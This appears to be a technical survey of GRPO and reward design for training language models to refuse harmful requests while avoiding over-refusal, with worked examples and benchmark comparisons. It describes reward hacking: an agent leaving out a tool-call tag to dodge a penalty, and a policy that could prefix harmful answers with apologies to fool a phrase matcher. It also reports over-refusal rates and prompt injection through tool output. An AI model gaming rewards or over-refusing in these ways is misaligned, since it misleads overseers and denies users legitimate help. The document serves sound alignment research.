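1. A frozen copy of the current policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, writes $G$ replies $y_1, \dots, y_G$ to a prompt $x$.
2. A scoring procedure gives them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$.
3. The trainer works out the mean $\bar r$ and the standard deviation $s$ of these rewards, and gives every token of reply $i$ the advantage

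$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}.$$

4. The trainer adjusts the policy's weights $\theta$ to increase an objective built from these advantages, then moves on to new prompts.

Subtracting the mean makes the updates less noisy without changing their direction on average. The gradient of the expected reward is $\mathbb{E}[r\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$. For any constant $b$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0,$$

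so a trainer can subtract a constant from every reward for free. The group mean is not quite a constant, because it includes the reply's own score, but this only shrinks the expected update by a factor of $1 - 1/G$.

Each token $t$ of reply $i$ contributes

$$\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{i,t}$$

to the objective. GRPO averages these contributions over the tokens of each reply, then over the $G$ replies and over the prompts. Here

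$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}$$

is the ratio of a token's probability now to its probability when the reply was written. The clip function limits this ratio to a narrow range. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and the advantage is positive, a token that has become 20% more probable adds nothing further to the objective. If the advantage is negative, the limit is 20% less probable. This matters when the trainer takes several steps on the same replies. Shao and colleagues took only one, so the ratio was still 1, clipping had no effect, and the reward part of the update was just $A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, averaged over tokens and replies.

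The last term is the KL penalty, which GRPO estimates at each token as

$$D_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1.$$

The penalty is zero when the policy and the reference model give the token the same probability, and positive otherwise. If the policy gives it 0.5 and the reference gives it 0.25, the penalty is 0.19 before multiplying by $\beta$. PPO usually subtracts the penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO keeps it out of the rewards and therefore out of the advantages. Shao and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.04 and sampled 64 replies per question.

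### Eight replies to a harmful prompt

Suppose the policy writes eight replies to a harmful prompt, and a refusal scores 1 and compliance scores 0.

| Refusals out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of each refusal | Advantage of each compliant reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none present | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
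| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none present |

If a share $p$ of the replies to a harmful prompt refuse, each refusal gets a score of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each compliant reply gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. The rarer behavior gets the score that is larger in magnitude, so training strongly reinforces occasional refusals early on and strongly discourages occasional compliant replies later. For a benign prompt the signs are reversed, so a single refusal among seven helpful answers gets −2.65.

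When none or all of the eight sampled responses are refusals, the advantage formula divides zero by zero, and implementations set the advantages to zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves, as a general property of GRPO, that the reward part of the update then vanishes, leaving only the KL penalty if there is one. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) confirmed this on 190 mathematics problems that a small model had solved either every time or never in 512 attempts. The KL penalty dominated the updates on these problems. On a harmful prompt that the reference model also answers, this penalty pulls the policy back towards answering.

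### When every reply complies

Eight refusals leave little to learn, but eight harmful answers leave everything to learn, and GRPO treats the two groups identically. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, calculate how often a group is mixed. If each reply refuses independently with probability $p$, the chance of getting at least one of each kind is

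$$P_{\text{mix}} = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

If each reply is independently safe with probability $p$, the chance that a group of eight contains both safe and unsafe replies is 99% when $p$ is 0.5, 57% when it is 0.1, and 8% when it is 0.01. Chen and colleagues argue that training makes reasoning models more consistent, so that $p$ tends towards 0 or 1. A model may reason about a request in eight different ways and still answer it every time. When they trained Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models on harmful prompts with a binary safety reward, half of the eight-reply groups were entirely unsafe.

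They also found that the unsafe replies became more varied during training. Their explanation involves an entropy bonus, an optional term that rewards the policy for spreading its probability over more replies. If all the replies within reach are unsafe and equally rewarded, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\alpha}$, with

$$\alpha = \frac{\lambda_{\text{KL}}}{\lambda_{\text{KL}} + \lambda_H},$$

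where $\lambda_{\text{KL}}$ and $\lambda_H$ are the strengths of the KL penalty and the bonus. With equal strengths, two unsafe replies that had probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 move to 0.75 and 0.25. The policy explores, but only among harmful answers. The result depends on having the bonus, which the original GRPO objective does not include.

In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) encountered unanimous groups while training Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests disguised by rewriting. They used about 800 plain requests that the model already refused and about 800 rewritten ones that it answered. GRPO raised the refusal rate on the rewritten requests from 0% to 48%. They then sampled many more replies at a high temperature, which makes unlikely text more common, and trained the model to imitate the best refusals. When the model produced no refusal, another model wrote one.

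Trainers can also make refusals more common before GRPO starts. Raising the refusal probability $p$ from 0.01 to 0.1 makes mixed groups about seven times as frequent. Sampling more replies per group also helps, but at $p = 0.01$ even 64 replies give a mixed group only 47% of the time. In *From Shallow to Deep*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) start replies from harmful text so that some continue it and others switch to a refusal.

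Chen and colleagues tested imitation followed by GRPO on Qwen3-8B. Their main measure averages the harmful-reply rates on three benchmarks with the over-refusal rate on XSTest. This average was 19.57% before training, 15.52% after GRPO alone, and 12.49% after imitation and GRPO. Three published fixes for vanishing advantages did slightly worse than plain GRPO, at 16.09% to 16.54%. If all eight answers in a group are harmful, changing how advantages are calculated does not by itself add a refusal to the group.

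Their own method, Beacon, keeps imitation going throughout. For harmful prompts it maximises

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t}),$$

where $y^*$ is a safe example reply of $T$ tokens. The second term still supplies a direction when all the advantages are zero. Beacon also drops the quarter of replies whose advantages contrast least, uses different rewards for harmful and benign prompts, and applies the KL penalty only to benign ones. Its average error was 1.88%.

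The examples' contribution to this is less clear. Without them, Beacon still reached 4.68%, so its other changes account for most of the improvement over plain GRPO. The results of the same tests are also inconsistent. One version is listed with an average error of 2.36% and an XSTest over-refusal rate of 14.40%, but that over-refusal rate alone would bring an average of four rates to at least 3.6%.

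### Dropping unanimous groups

*DAPO* (2025), a modified version of GRPO from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards groups in which every reply is right or every reply is wrong, and samples new prompts until the batch is full. In the paper's tests on AIME, a mathematics competition, adding this filter to DAPO's other changes raised the score from 42 to 50. Another change raises the upper clipping limit from 0.20 to 0.28. Under the usual limit, a token with a probability of 0.01 can reach only 0.012 before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further. This could also slow the increase in refusals that the model rarely produces.

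The benefit of filtering may vary between set-ups. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that it increased the computation per step and held back accuracy after about step 75. A more basic problem for refusal is that filtering saves computation by discarding prompts whose replies all refuse, but also discards those whose replies all comply, on which the policy is least safe. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) raises the same objection to discarding hard mathematics problems, and samples more replies to them instead.

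Choosing prompts of moderate difficulty in advance gives more mixed groups at first, but it similarly keeps the hardest harmful prompts out of training. The selection also goes out of date, because the policy may soon always refuse a prompt that it refused half the time at the start. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends logging the share of unanimous groups from the first step, since training can stall without obvious signs. It also suggests a reward with a range of values instead of only 0 and 1. A graded reward would separate eight harmful answers by how harmful they are, but it would then reinforce the least harmful of them, which still complies with the request.

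### Small differences and full-sized updates

Graded rewards cause another problem when every reply is a refusal. Suppose four polite refusals score 0.91 and four blunter ones score 0.90. The mean is 0.905 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are +1 and −1. They would be the same if four replies had refused and the other four had given instructions for a bomb. If the 0.01 difference is only judge noise, the policy gets a full-sized update in a random direction. DAPO's filter does not remove the group, because its scores are not all equal.

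The CHASE training had groups of this kind. Compliance scored 0, and refusals scored between 0.55 and 1 depending on quality. Markasserithodi and colleagues write that the plain requests, which the model already refused, gave almost no signal after normalisation. By the formula, that is true only if the differences between the refusals' scores are small compared with the small constant that implementations add to the divisor. Otherwise, the training signal for improving those refusals is about as strong as the signal for teaching the model to refuse at all.

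*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes a version called Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation. The polite and blunt refusals then get advantages of +0.005 and −0.005, while an even split between refusal and compliance gives +0.5 and −0.5.

Removing the division also has a cost. With binary scores and a large group, the expected GRPO update for a prompt is

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}},$$

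where $p$ is the probability of success, here refusing a harmful request. Dr. GRPO's update is $\nabla_\theta\, p$. As *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains, the division therefore gives extra weight to the easiest and hardest prompts. The multiplier is 2 at $p = 0.5$ and about 10 at $p = 0.01$. That extra weight is useful on harmful requests that the policy nearly always answers, provided the group is large enough to include a refusal. The division is therefore more defensible with binary scores than with finely graded ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) found that removing it improved scores by 0.06 on average, but the task was expressing uncertainty, so this says little about refusal.

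Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the length of each reply. Under the original objective, a token in a 500-token harmful answer counts for one twenty-fifth as much as a token in a 20-token refusal with an advantage of the same size. Without this division, long harmful answers would contribute much more to the update. In the mathematics experiments, the change made wrong answers substantially shorter.

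### Weighting prompts by difficulty

A trainer can also weight each prompt after the division, where the weight no longer cancels out. Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment*, do this in a version of GRPO called GRPO-S:

$$A_i = \alpha(x)\,\frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}.$$

A classifier's confidence about intent could enter in the same place, so that uncertain labels really do lead to smaller updates.

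GRPO-S is part of a larger method, DR-IRL, which begins with example refusals in seven categories of harm. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of good behavior, turns these into a separate reward model for each category. The coefficient $\alpha$ is the product of two factors. One compares the policy's reply with the example refusal:

$$\alpha^D = \frac{\sigma(\delta)}{\sigma(\bar\delta)},$$

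where $\delta$ is one minus their similarity and $\bar\delta$ is the category's average. The other depends on how far the reward model scores the example refusals above the policy's own replies across the category, after removing outliers.

Cheng and colleagues treat a large difference from the example as a sign of an easier prompt, and give such prompts more weight. This seems inconsistent with their description of the training as emphasising the most challenging cases. However, a reply very unlike a refusal may be a harmful answer, in which case the extra weight goes to a prompt where the policy is failing. The effect is limited either way. If $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1, the first factor ranges only from 0.68 to 1.46. And if all the rewards in a group are equal, the advantages are zero and stay zero when multiplied by $\alpha$.

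On StrongREJECT, a benchmark that scores the safety of responses to harmful requests from 0 to 1, DR-IRL raised Llama-3.1-8B from 0.419 to 0.936 and Qwen-2-7B from 0.387 to 0.880. STAIR, another method that trains models to reason about safety, reached 0.880 and 0.849, respectively. Removing both factors from $\alpha$ lowered Llama's score by about 0.08, which is the most direct evidence that the weighting helps.

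The comparison with plain GRPO, which scored 0.811 on Llama and 0.516 on Qwen, is hard to trust. Five of the eight figures for GRPO on Llama are identical to those for direct preference optimisation. On Qwen, seven of the eight GRPO figures differ from PPO's by exactly half a percentage point. DR-IRL trains only on harmful prompts, and its harmlessness tests count refusals as successes, so they cannot detect over-refusal.

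### Adding benign prompts

If every training prompt is harmful, a policy that refuses everything gets the highest possible reward. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 this way with GRPO. Its defence rate (the share of harmful requests with which it did not comply) rose from 46.4% to 99.9%, but its average over-refusal rate on three sets of benign prompts rose from 1.7% to 74.3%. Adding benign training prompts that contained the same alarming words cut over-refusal to 28.7% and lowered the defence rate only to 98.4%.

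Without the added prompts, the reward was almost at its maximum after about 40 steps, but over-refusal kept rising until about step 100. After that, the training signal became very weak. A policy at this point gets little further correction because its replies to harmful prompts all score well.

Benign prompts correct the problem only if the policy sometimes answers them. If all eight replies to a benign request are refusals, the advantages are again zero. This is a reason to include benign prompts from the start. Most of their groups initially give no signal, but the first refusal in a group gets a large negative advantage. Markasserithodi and colleagues left benign prompts out of their GRPO stage because the model already answered them well, and added them only in the imitation stage. The final model refused none of 100 ordinary benign prompts, but complied with only 44.4% of the safe prompts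 in XSTest. Its score on MT-Bench, a general test of conversation and reasoning, fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10.

Harmful and benign prompts can have unequal influence on training even when there are equal numbers of each. If 80 of 100 harmful groups are unanimous but 20 of 100 benign groups are, four fifths of the groups with a signal are benign. A filter like DAPO's preserves that imbalance when it refills the batch. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes earlier work on multi-task training that found large differences of this kind and used a sampler that keeps the intended ratio after filtering.

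### Comparisons with imitation and preference training

The experiments by Chen and colleagues allow the broadest comparison. They trained on data from ThinkSafe, an imitation method that trains a model on safe replies it generated itself. The table gives the average error in percent.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | ThinkSafe (imitation) | Beacon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.58 | 24.94 | 5.05 | 1.69 |
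| Qwen3-8B | 19.57 | 15.52 | 4.50 | 1.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 43.73 | 24.69 | 29.46 | 16.26 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 39.10 | 16.12 | 19.09 | 6.27 |

Imitation was far better than GRPO on the Qwen models and somewhat worse on the DeepSeek ones. On the last of these, however, GRPO refused 25.60% of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 1.60% for ThinkSafe. GRPO also lowered that model's average reasoning score from 67.68% to 63.33%, while ThinkSafe left it almost unchanged at 67.57%. Direct preference optimisation, which Chen and colleagues tested only on Qwen3-8B, had an average error of 17.92%, slightly worse than GRPO's. GPT-6 and human graders scored the main methods on that model similarly to Llama Guard 3, the original grader.

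The choice of examples can matter more than the choice between imitation and GRPO. Training the same Qwen3-8B model to imitate direct refusals increased its average error to 23.00%, because over-refusal on XSTest rose from 0.40% to 37.60%.

Liu and colleagues compared imitation with GRPO on three models, but they used different training prompts for each method, so the differences may come partly from the data. On the 7-billion-parameter model, GRPO had a higher defence rate than imitation (99.9% against 90.2%) but also more over-refusal (74.3% against 48.7%). On a 14-billion-parameter model, GRPO did better on both measures, with a defence rate of 99.5% against 95.4% and over-refusal of 42.3% against 45.0%. It also did better on both for Qwen3-4B.

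When Liu and colleagues added both a term that made the policy less dependent on formatting and benign prompts containing alarming words, GRPO did better than imitation on all three models. On the smallest, Qwen3-4B, GRPO had a defence rate of 98.3% and an over-refusal rate of 18.7%, compared with 88.1% and 27.7% for imitation with the same additions.

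## Reward functions for refusing and for helping

GRPO and PPO move a policy towards the replies that score highest, so the reward determines what the policy learns to do with a harmful request. One approach is to judge whether the request is harmful and, if it is, reward the policy for refusing. Another is to judge how much harm the reply could do.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

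Reinforcement learning treats a task as a sequence of states. In each state the policy takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. When a language model writes a reply, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. If the only reward comes after the last token, the policy gets little guidance about which tokens helped, so trainers often add rewards at earlier tokens.

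*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identifies which additions to a reward function leave the best policy unchanged. Klassen's slides on the paper (2016) show how other additions can change it, using the example of a bicycle that moves along a row of positions to a goal. Each step gives a reward of -1, and reaching the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, the trainer adds 3 for every step towards the goal. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back still gives -1, so the bicycle can go back and forth forever, gaining 1 per round trip. Researchers training an agent to ride a bicycle in 1998 ran into this problem when the agent rode in circles around its starting point.

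The additions that avoid this have the form

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are the states before and after the action, and $\Phi$ is any function that gives each state a number (its potential). The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much value a reward loses with each step of delay. If the bicycle's positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a step forward still earns an extra 3, but a step back now loses 3. A round trip costs 2, exactly as it did before the trainer added anything.

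The proof takes a few lines. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. It satisfies

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big].$$

Subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from both sides and rearranging gives

$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[R + F(s,s') + \gamma \max_{a'}\big(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big)\big].$$

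So $Q^* - \Phi$ satisfies the same equation for the new reward $R + F$. Since $\Phi(s)$ is the same for every action in a given state, subtracting it doesn't change which action is best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy score best.

For a language model with $\gamma = 1$, the additions over a reply of $T$ tokens cancel in pairs:

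$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

All finished replies share one potential, usually zero, so the total shaping reward is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same for every reply to a given prompt. If GRPO scores whole replies, subtracting the group mean cancels this total, and the shaping has no effect. Shaping can help only an algorithm that credits individual tokens, as PPO does with its value model.

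*Length Value Model* (2026) draws the same distinction for reply length. A direct penalty on long replies changes the policy's objective, while potential-based shaping only spreads information about the final outcome over the tokens. The guarantee also requires the potential to stay fixed during training, which would rule out a probe on the policy's own hidden states because those states change with every update.

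A classifier penalty generally lacks the potential-based form. Suppose a helpfulness model gives bomb-making instructions 0.9 and a refusal 0.2, and the trainer subtracts 1 from any reply that a classifier flags as harmful. The instructions now score −0.1, so the refusal is best. The penalty is meant to change which reply is best, which potential-based shaping cannot do. But the classifier's mistakes, like wrong labels, can also change the best reply. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out more generally that improvised bonuses and penalties are not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, even if the policy can collect each one only once.

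Subtracting an intent score that depends only on the prompt would have no effect, because it would lower the reward for every reply to that prompt equally. The score has to change the reward for refusing relative to the reward for answering.

### Rules added to a helpfulness score

In 2024, OpenAI published a method that adds many small judgments about a reply to a general helpfulness score. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, start from yes-or-no propositions such as "the reply contains a short apology", "the reply criticises the user" and "the reply complies with at least part of the request". A language model grades each proposition, and its probability of answering "yes" becomes a feature $\phi_i$. The total reward is

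$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y) = R_{\text{help}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y).$$

The desirable propositions depend on the type of request. A request for criminal advice should get a brief refusal without moralising, a request for methods of self-harm should get a refusal that also acknowledges the user's feelings, and a benign request should get an answer. For each type of request, written rules rank replies as ideal, less good or unacceptable.

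The weights $w_i$ have to be large enough to overrule the helpfulness model when it prefers a harmful answer. Mu and colleagues generated four replies of differing quality to each of about 6,700 prompts and fitted the weights by minimising

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_b) - R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_a)\big)$$

averaged over the pairs in which the rules rank $y_a$ above $y_b$. The loss is zero once the better reply leads by at least 1. Suppose the helpfulness model gives a harmful answer 2.0 and a clean refusal 0.5. The loss is 2.5. If the fitted weights add 1.5 for refusing and subtract 1.5 for complying, the refusal scores 2.0, the harmful answer scores 0.5, and the loss is zero. With only about 20 features per type of response, the fit takes a few minutes on a laptop.

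The method needs little human labelling. The researchers labelled 518 replies by hand to refine the grader's instructions. But grading requires a strong model. Accuracy on those replies ranged from 43.8% for the smallest grader to 93.6% for the largest, and policies trained with larger graders refused fewer benign requests.

The table compares three ways of training a model roughly the size of GPT-4. The first two columns show human judgments. The last uses Llama Guard 2 on unsafe prompts from real conversations.

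| Training data and reward | Replies without unsafe content (%) | Benign prompts not refused (%) | Safe replies to unsafe real prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6 | 98.1 | 85.7 |
| Added human safety ratings | 100.0 | 84.7 | 98.8 |
| Added rule-based reward | 97.3 | 97.0 | 95.2 |

The rules removed most of the over-refusal seen with the human ratings, but made the model somewhat less safe. Part of the difference comes from the balance of the human data rather than from people being worse judges. The first model that Mu and colleagues trained on those ratings refused every benign prompt in their evaluation. They traced this to having too few examples that ranked refusals of benign prompts low, and had to fix the data.

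Rule-based rewards still require classifying requests. A moderation model selects the safety-related prompts, and the category of each prompt determines which rules apply. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* states that the company had used the method since the launch of GPT-4. It also warns that moving safety checks from people to AI can reduce human oversight and amplify a biased grader's errors.

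### AlphaAlign's three rewards

AlphaAlign replaces the long list of propositions with a harm label for each prompt and a test for whether the answer is a refusal. Its prompt tells the policy to reason about safety between one pair of tags and then write its answer between another. Let $V_f$ be 1 if the output has this structure and 0 otherwise, and let $V_r$ be 1 if the answer is a refusal. The safety reward is

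$$R_s = \begin{cases} r_f V_f + r_a V_r & \text{if the prompt is harmful,}\\ r_f V_f - r_a V_r & \text{if the prompt is benign,}\end{cases}$$

where $r_f$ and $r_a$ set the sizes of the format and accuracy rewards. The label thus reverses the sign of the reward for refusing.

The safety reward alone would not distinguish a careful answer from a useless one, so Zhang and colleagues add a helpfulness reward on benign prompts. A reward model scores all the answers in the group, and the trainer normalises these scores as GRPO does. Answers above the group's mean keep their normalised score, while answers below it and refusals get 0. Zhang and colleagues avoid negative scores for mediocre answers because such scores could interfere with the safety reward.

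Suppose $r_f = r_a = 1$ and the policy writes four replies to the Python question, the last of which is a refusal. Their raw helpfulness scores are 3, 2, 1 and −2, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.87. The table also shows four replies to a harmful prompt.

| Prompt | Reply | Format | Accuracy | Helpfulness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Good answer | 1 | 0 | 1.07 | 2.07 |
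| Benign | Fair answer | 1 | 0 | 0.53 | 1.53 |
| Benign | Weak answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Benign | Refusal | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Refusal | 1 | 1 | none | 2 |
| Harmful | Another refusal | 1 | 1 | none | 2 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | 1 | 0 | none | 1 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer without the tags | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |

A well-formatted harmful answer still earns 1, but a refusal earns more. The helpfulness scores depend on the rest of the group. Without the refusal, the mean would be 2 and the fair answer would get no helpfulness reward.

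AlphaAlign uses GRPO's normalisation for helpfulness but updates the policy with PPO. If all eight rollouts comply with a harmful prompt and each receives a reward of 1, GRPO would give them all an advantage of zero. In PPO, if the value model predicts a reward of 1.5, the advantages are negative and the policy moves away from those replies, at least until the value model learns to predict 1.

Zhang and colleagues trained on 3,000 benign prompts and 3,000 harmful ones, half of which were reworded to disguise the request. They also trained on XSTest, so they measured over-refusal on the benign questions in another benchmark, CoCoNot. PAIR is an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting a harmful request until the target model complies, and GSM8K is a set of school math problems. Each cell gives the percentage before and after training.

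| Model | PAIR attack success | WildGuardTest attack success | Over-refusal on CoCoNot | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67.7 → 4.6 | 31.6 → 6.4 | 11.1 → 8.7 | 69.9 → 74.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.8 → 0.6 | 14.0 → 2.4 | 11.1 → 8.7 | 79.0 → 70.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.4 → 0.2 | 27.1 → 0.3 | 3.7 → 6.9 | 76.8 → 79.7 |

Attack success fell sharply on all three models, but the side effects varied. Over-refusal nearly doubled on the largest model, and Llama lost more than eight points in mathematics. Circuit Breakers, which disrupts the hidden states that lead to harmful text, resulted in less over-refusal on the largest model, at 1.1%. However, that model complied with 5.8% of the plain harmful requests in StrongREJECT, compared with none for the AlphaAlign model.

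In an ablation, removing the helpfulness reward reduced general ability, and including it did not weaken safety. Zhang and colleagues also trained the pretrained model Qwen2.5-3B on the safety reward alone. It learned to recognise harmful requests early in training, and its over-refusal rate kept falling afterwards. Subtracting reward for refusing benign prompts can therefore reduce over-refusal even without a reward for answer quality.

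### What a list of phrases lets through

AlphaAlign counts an answer as a refusal if it contains any of about 20 phrases, including "I'm sorry", "I can't", "I cannot", "I am not" and "As an AI".

On a harmful prompt, an answer that begins "I'm sorry you're going through this" and then gives full instructions earns the same reward as a real refusal. A reply that warns of the danger and suggests someone to call, but uses no listed phrase, earns no more than a harmful answer. On a benign prompt, the answer "I am not sure which system you use, but this command should work" matches the list, so the policy loses the accuracy reward and gets nothing for helpfulness.

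A policy could exploit this by apologising before each harmful answer. The refusals Zhang and colleagues print all read "Sorry, I can't comply", which suggests that the policy usually refused in the form specified in its prompt. But their attack success rates would not reliably reveal the problem, because they measure attack success with the same phrase matcher, followed by Llama Guard. If a match is enough to count as a refusal, the test and the reward would both count an apology followed by a harmful answer as a refusal.

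The matcher also checks only the final answer, so the reward does not directly discourage harmful detail in the safety reasoning. The policy does receive a higher reward if that reasoning leads it to the right decision.

### Agents that call tools

An agent, a language model that can operate software tools, may delete files or send passwords without writing a harmful sentence. Harmful instructions may come from the user or be hidden in text that a web page or tool returns. *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (Sha, Tian and colleagues, 2025) therefore classifies both user requests and tools as benign, malicious or sensitive. Sensitive means that the action, such as deleting a directory, may be legitimate but is risky enough to need approval.

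The reward is a product of pass-or-fail checks, so failing any one of them gives zero. The output must always end properly and close its reasoning tags. The other checks depend on the label:

- On a benign request, the agent must make a correctly formatted tool call without asking for approval.
- On a malicious request, it must make no tool call and must clearly refuse.
- On a sensitive request, it must ask for approval, then act if the answer is yes and stop if it is no.
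- If a tool returns malicious instructions, it must warn the user and wait for approval in the same way.

For sensitive requests, let $C$ mean that the agent asked for approval, $A$ that it carried out the action, and $u$ the user's reply, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The reward, leaving out the format checks, is 1 if

$$C \wedge \big[(u=1 \wedge A) \vee (u=0 \wedge \neg A)\big]$$

is true and 0 otherwise. The training environment answers yes or no at random, so an agent that ignores the answer is right only about half the time.

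Sha and colleagues at first penalised only the tag that marks a tool call. The policy got around this by leaving out the tag while still trying to use tools on malicious requests. So they trained a classifier to recognise refusals and changed the reward to require a refusal as well.

The next table gives results for two model sizes. The malicious requests come from the researchers' own test. InjecAgent measures how often instructions hidden in tool output succeed, so lower scores are better. BFCL and BFCL-Live measure accuracy in ordinary tool use.

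| Model and training | Malicious requests handled (%) | InjecAgent attack score | BFCL (%) | BFCL-Live (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, none | 0.9 | 36.8 | 95.3 | 75.2 |
| 7B, user threats | 99.2 | 26.7 | 84.3 | 54.7 |
| 7B, user and tool threats | 99.9 | 28.3 | 91.3 | 54.7 |
| 14B, none | 5.6 | 12.4 | 95.5 | 74.8 |
| 14B, user threats | 97.3 | 51.4 | 68.5 | 32.2 |
| 14B, user and tool threats | 99.2 | 3.0 | 67.3 | 42.2 |

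Training the larger model to resist malicious users did not teach it to resist malicious tools. Training only on user threats made hidden instructions succeed about four times as often, and adding tool threats to the training fixed this. The near-perfect scores on malicious requests are less informative because DeepSeek models generated both the training prompts and the test. On Agent SafetyBench, a public benchmark, the larger model trained on both threats scored only 43.5, up from 31.9 with no defence.

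The larger model lost 28 points on BFCL and 33 on BFCL-Live, although Sha and colleagues conclude that the agents kept their usefulness. The reward for benign requests may be partly responsible. It checks that a tool call is present and has a name and arguments, but not whether the agent chose the right tool or solved the user's problem.

*RUBAS* (2026) scores an agent's whole run against a written rubric, so the reward can reflect the quality of the work. A run that hits the token limit before finishing gets a fixed reward of −0.5. *RUBAS* also subtracts 0.6 from the reward if the final reasoning is empty, because a policy can otherwise learn to satisfy the safety criteria by skipping its reasoning.

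### Safe-completions

A binary safety label doesn't distinguish degrees of harm, so Zhang and colleagues' reward penalizes joking about cheating as much as explaining how to make a bomb. In one of their examples, a user asks for "outrageous and humorous" strategies for a fictional exam-cheating contest, and the request is labeled unsafe. The AlphaAlign model refuses. Another model offers jokes about paper planes and coded blinking, which Zhang and colleagues count as a failure.

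OpenAI's alternative, which it introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, is to grade the harm in the reply. In the safe-completion method of Yuan and colleagues, one reward model gives each reply a safety score $s$ between 0 and 1. A reply that follows the content policy gets 1, a severe violation gets 0, and a borderline one falls in between. Another reward model gives a helpfulness score $h$, also between 0 and 1, and the reward is

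$$r = h \cdot s.$$

A reply can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining what the model will not do and offering a useful alternative. Take the request for the current, battery and wiring needed to set off a pyrotechnic charge, with invented scores:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full wiring specification | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
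| General principles with one risky detail | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Safety standards and a circuit template without numbers | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |

If the trainer added the scores instead, the full specification would get 1.0 and the bare refusal 1.1, so a reply could nearly make up for being dangerous by being useful. Multiplying the scores prevents this for severe violations, but in borderline cases a reply can still gain reward by trading some safety for helpfulness. For example, adding a detail that raises helpfulness from 0.7 to 0.9 increases the reward as long as the safety score, starting at 1.0, stays above 0.78.

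The main argument for grading replies is that a trainer often cannot know who is asking, as with the fireworks question, but a grader can read the reply. Refusal training also limits the policy to either answering a virology question in full, which might help someone cause an outbreak, or refusing it, which turns away every student and researcher. Rewarding safe partial answers gives the policy a better option to learn.

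Before reinforcement learning, the model learns by imitation to choose between a direct answer, a limited answer and a refusal with alternatives. OpenAI also changed its policy on illegal activity, which used to depend on whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing and now depends on whether the reply would make the harm materially easier to carry out. For example, the model may explain in general terms how car thieves work, but may not give a usable procedure.

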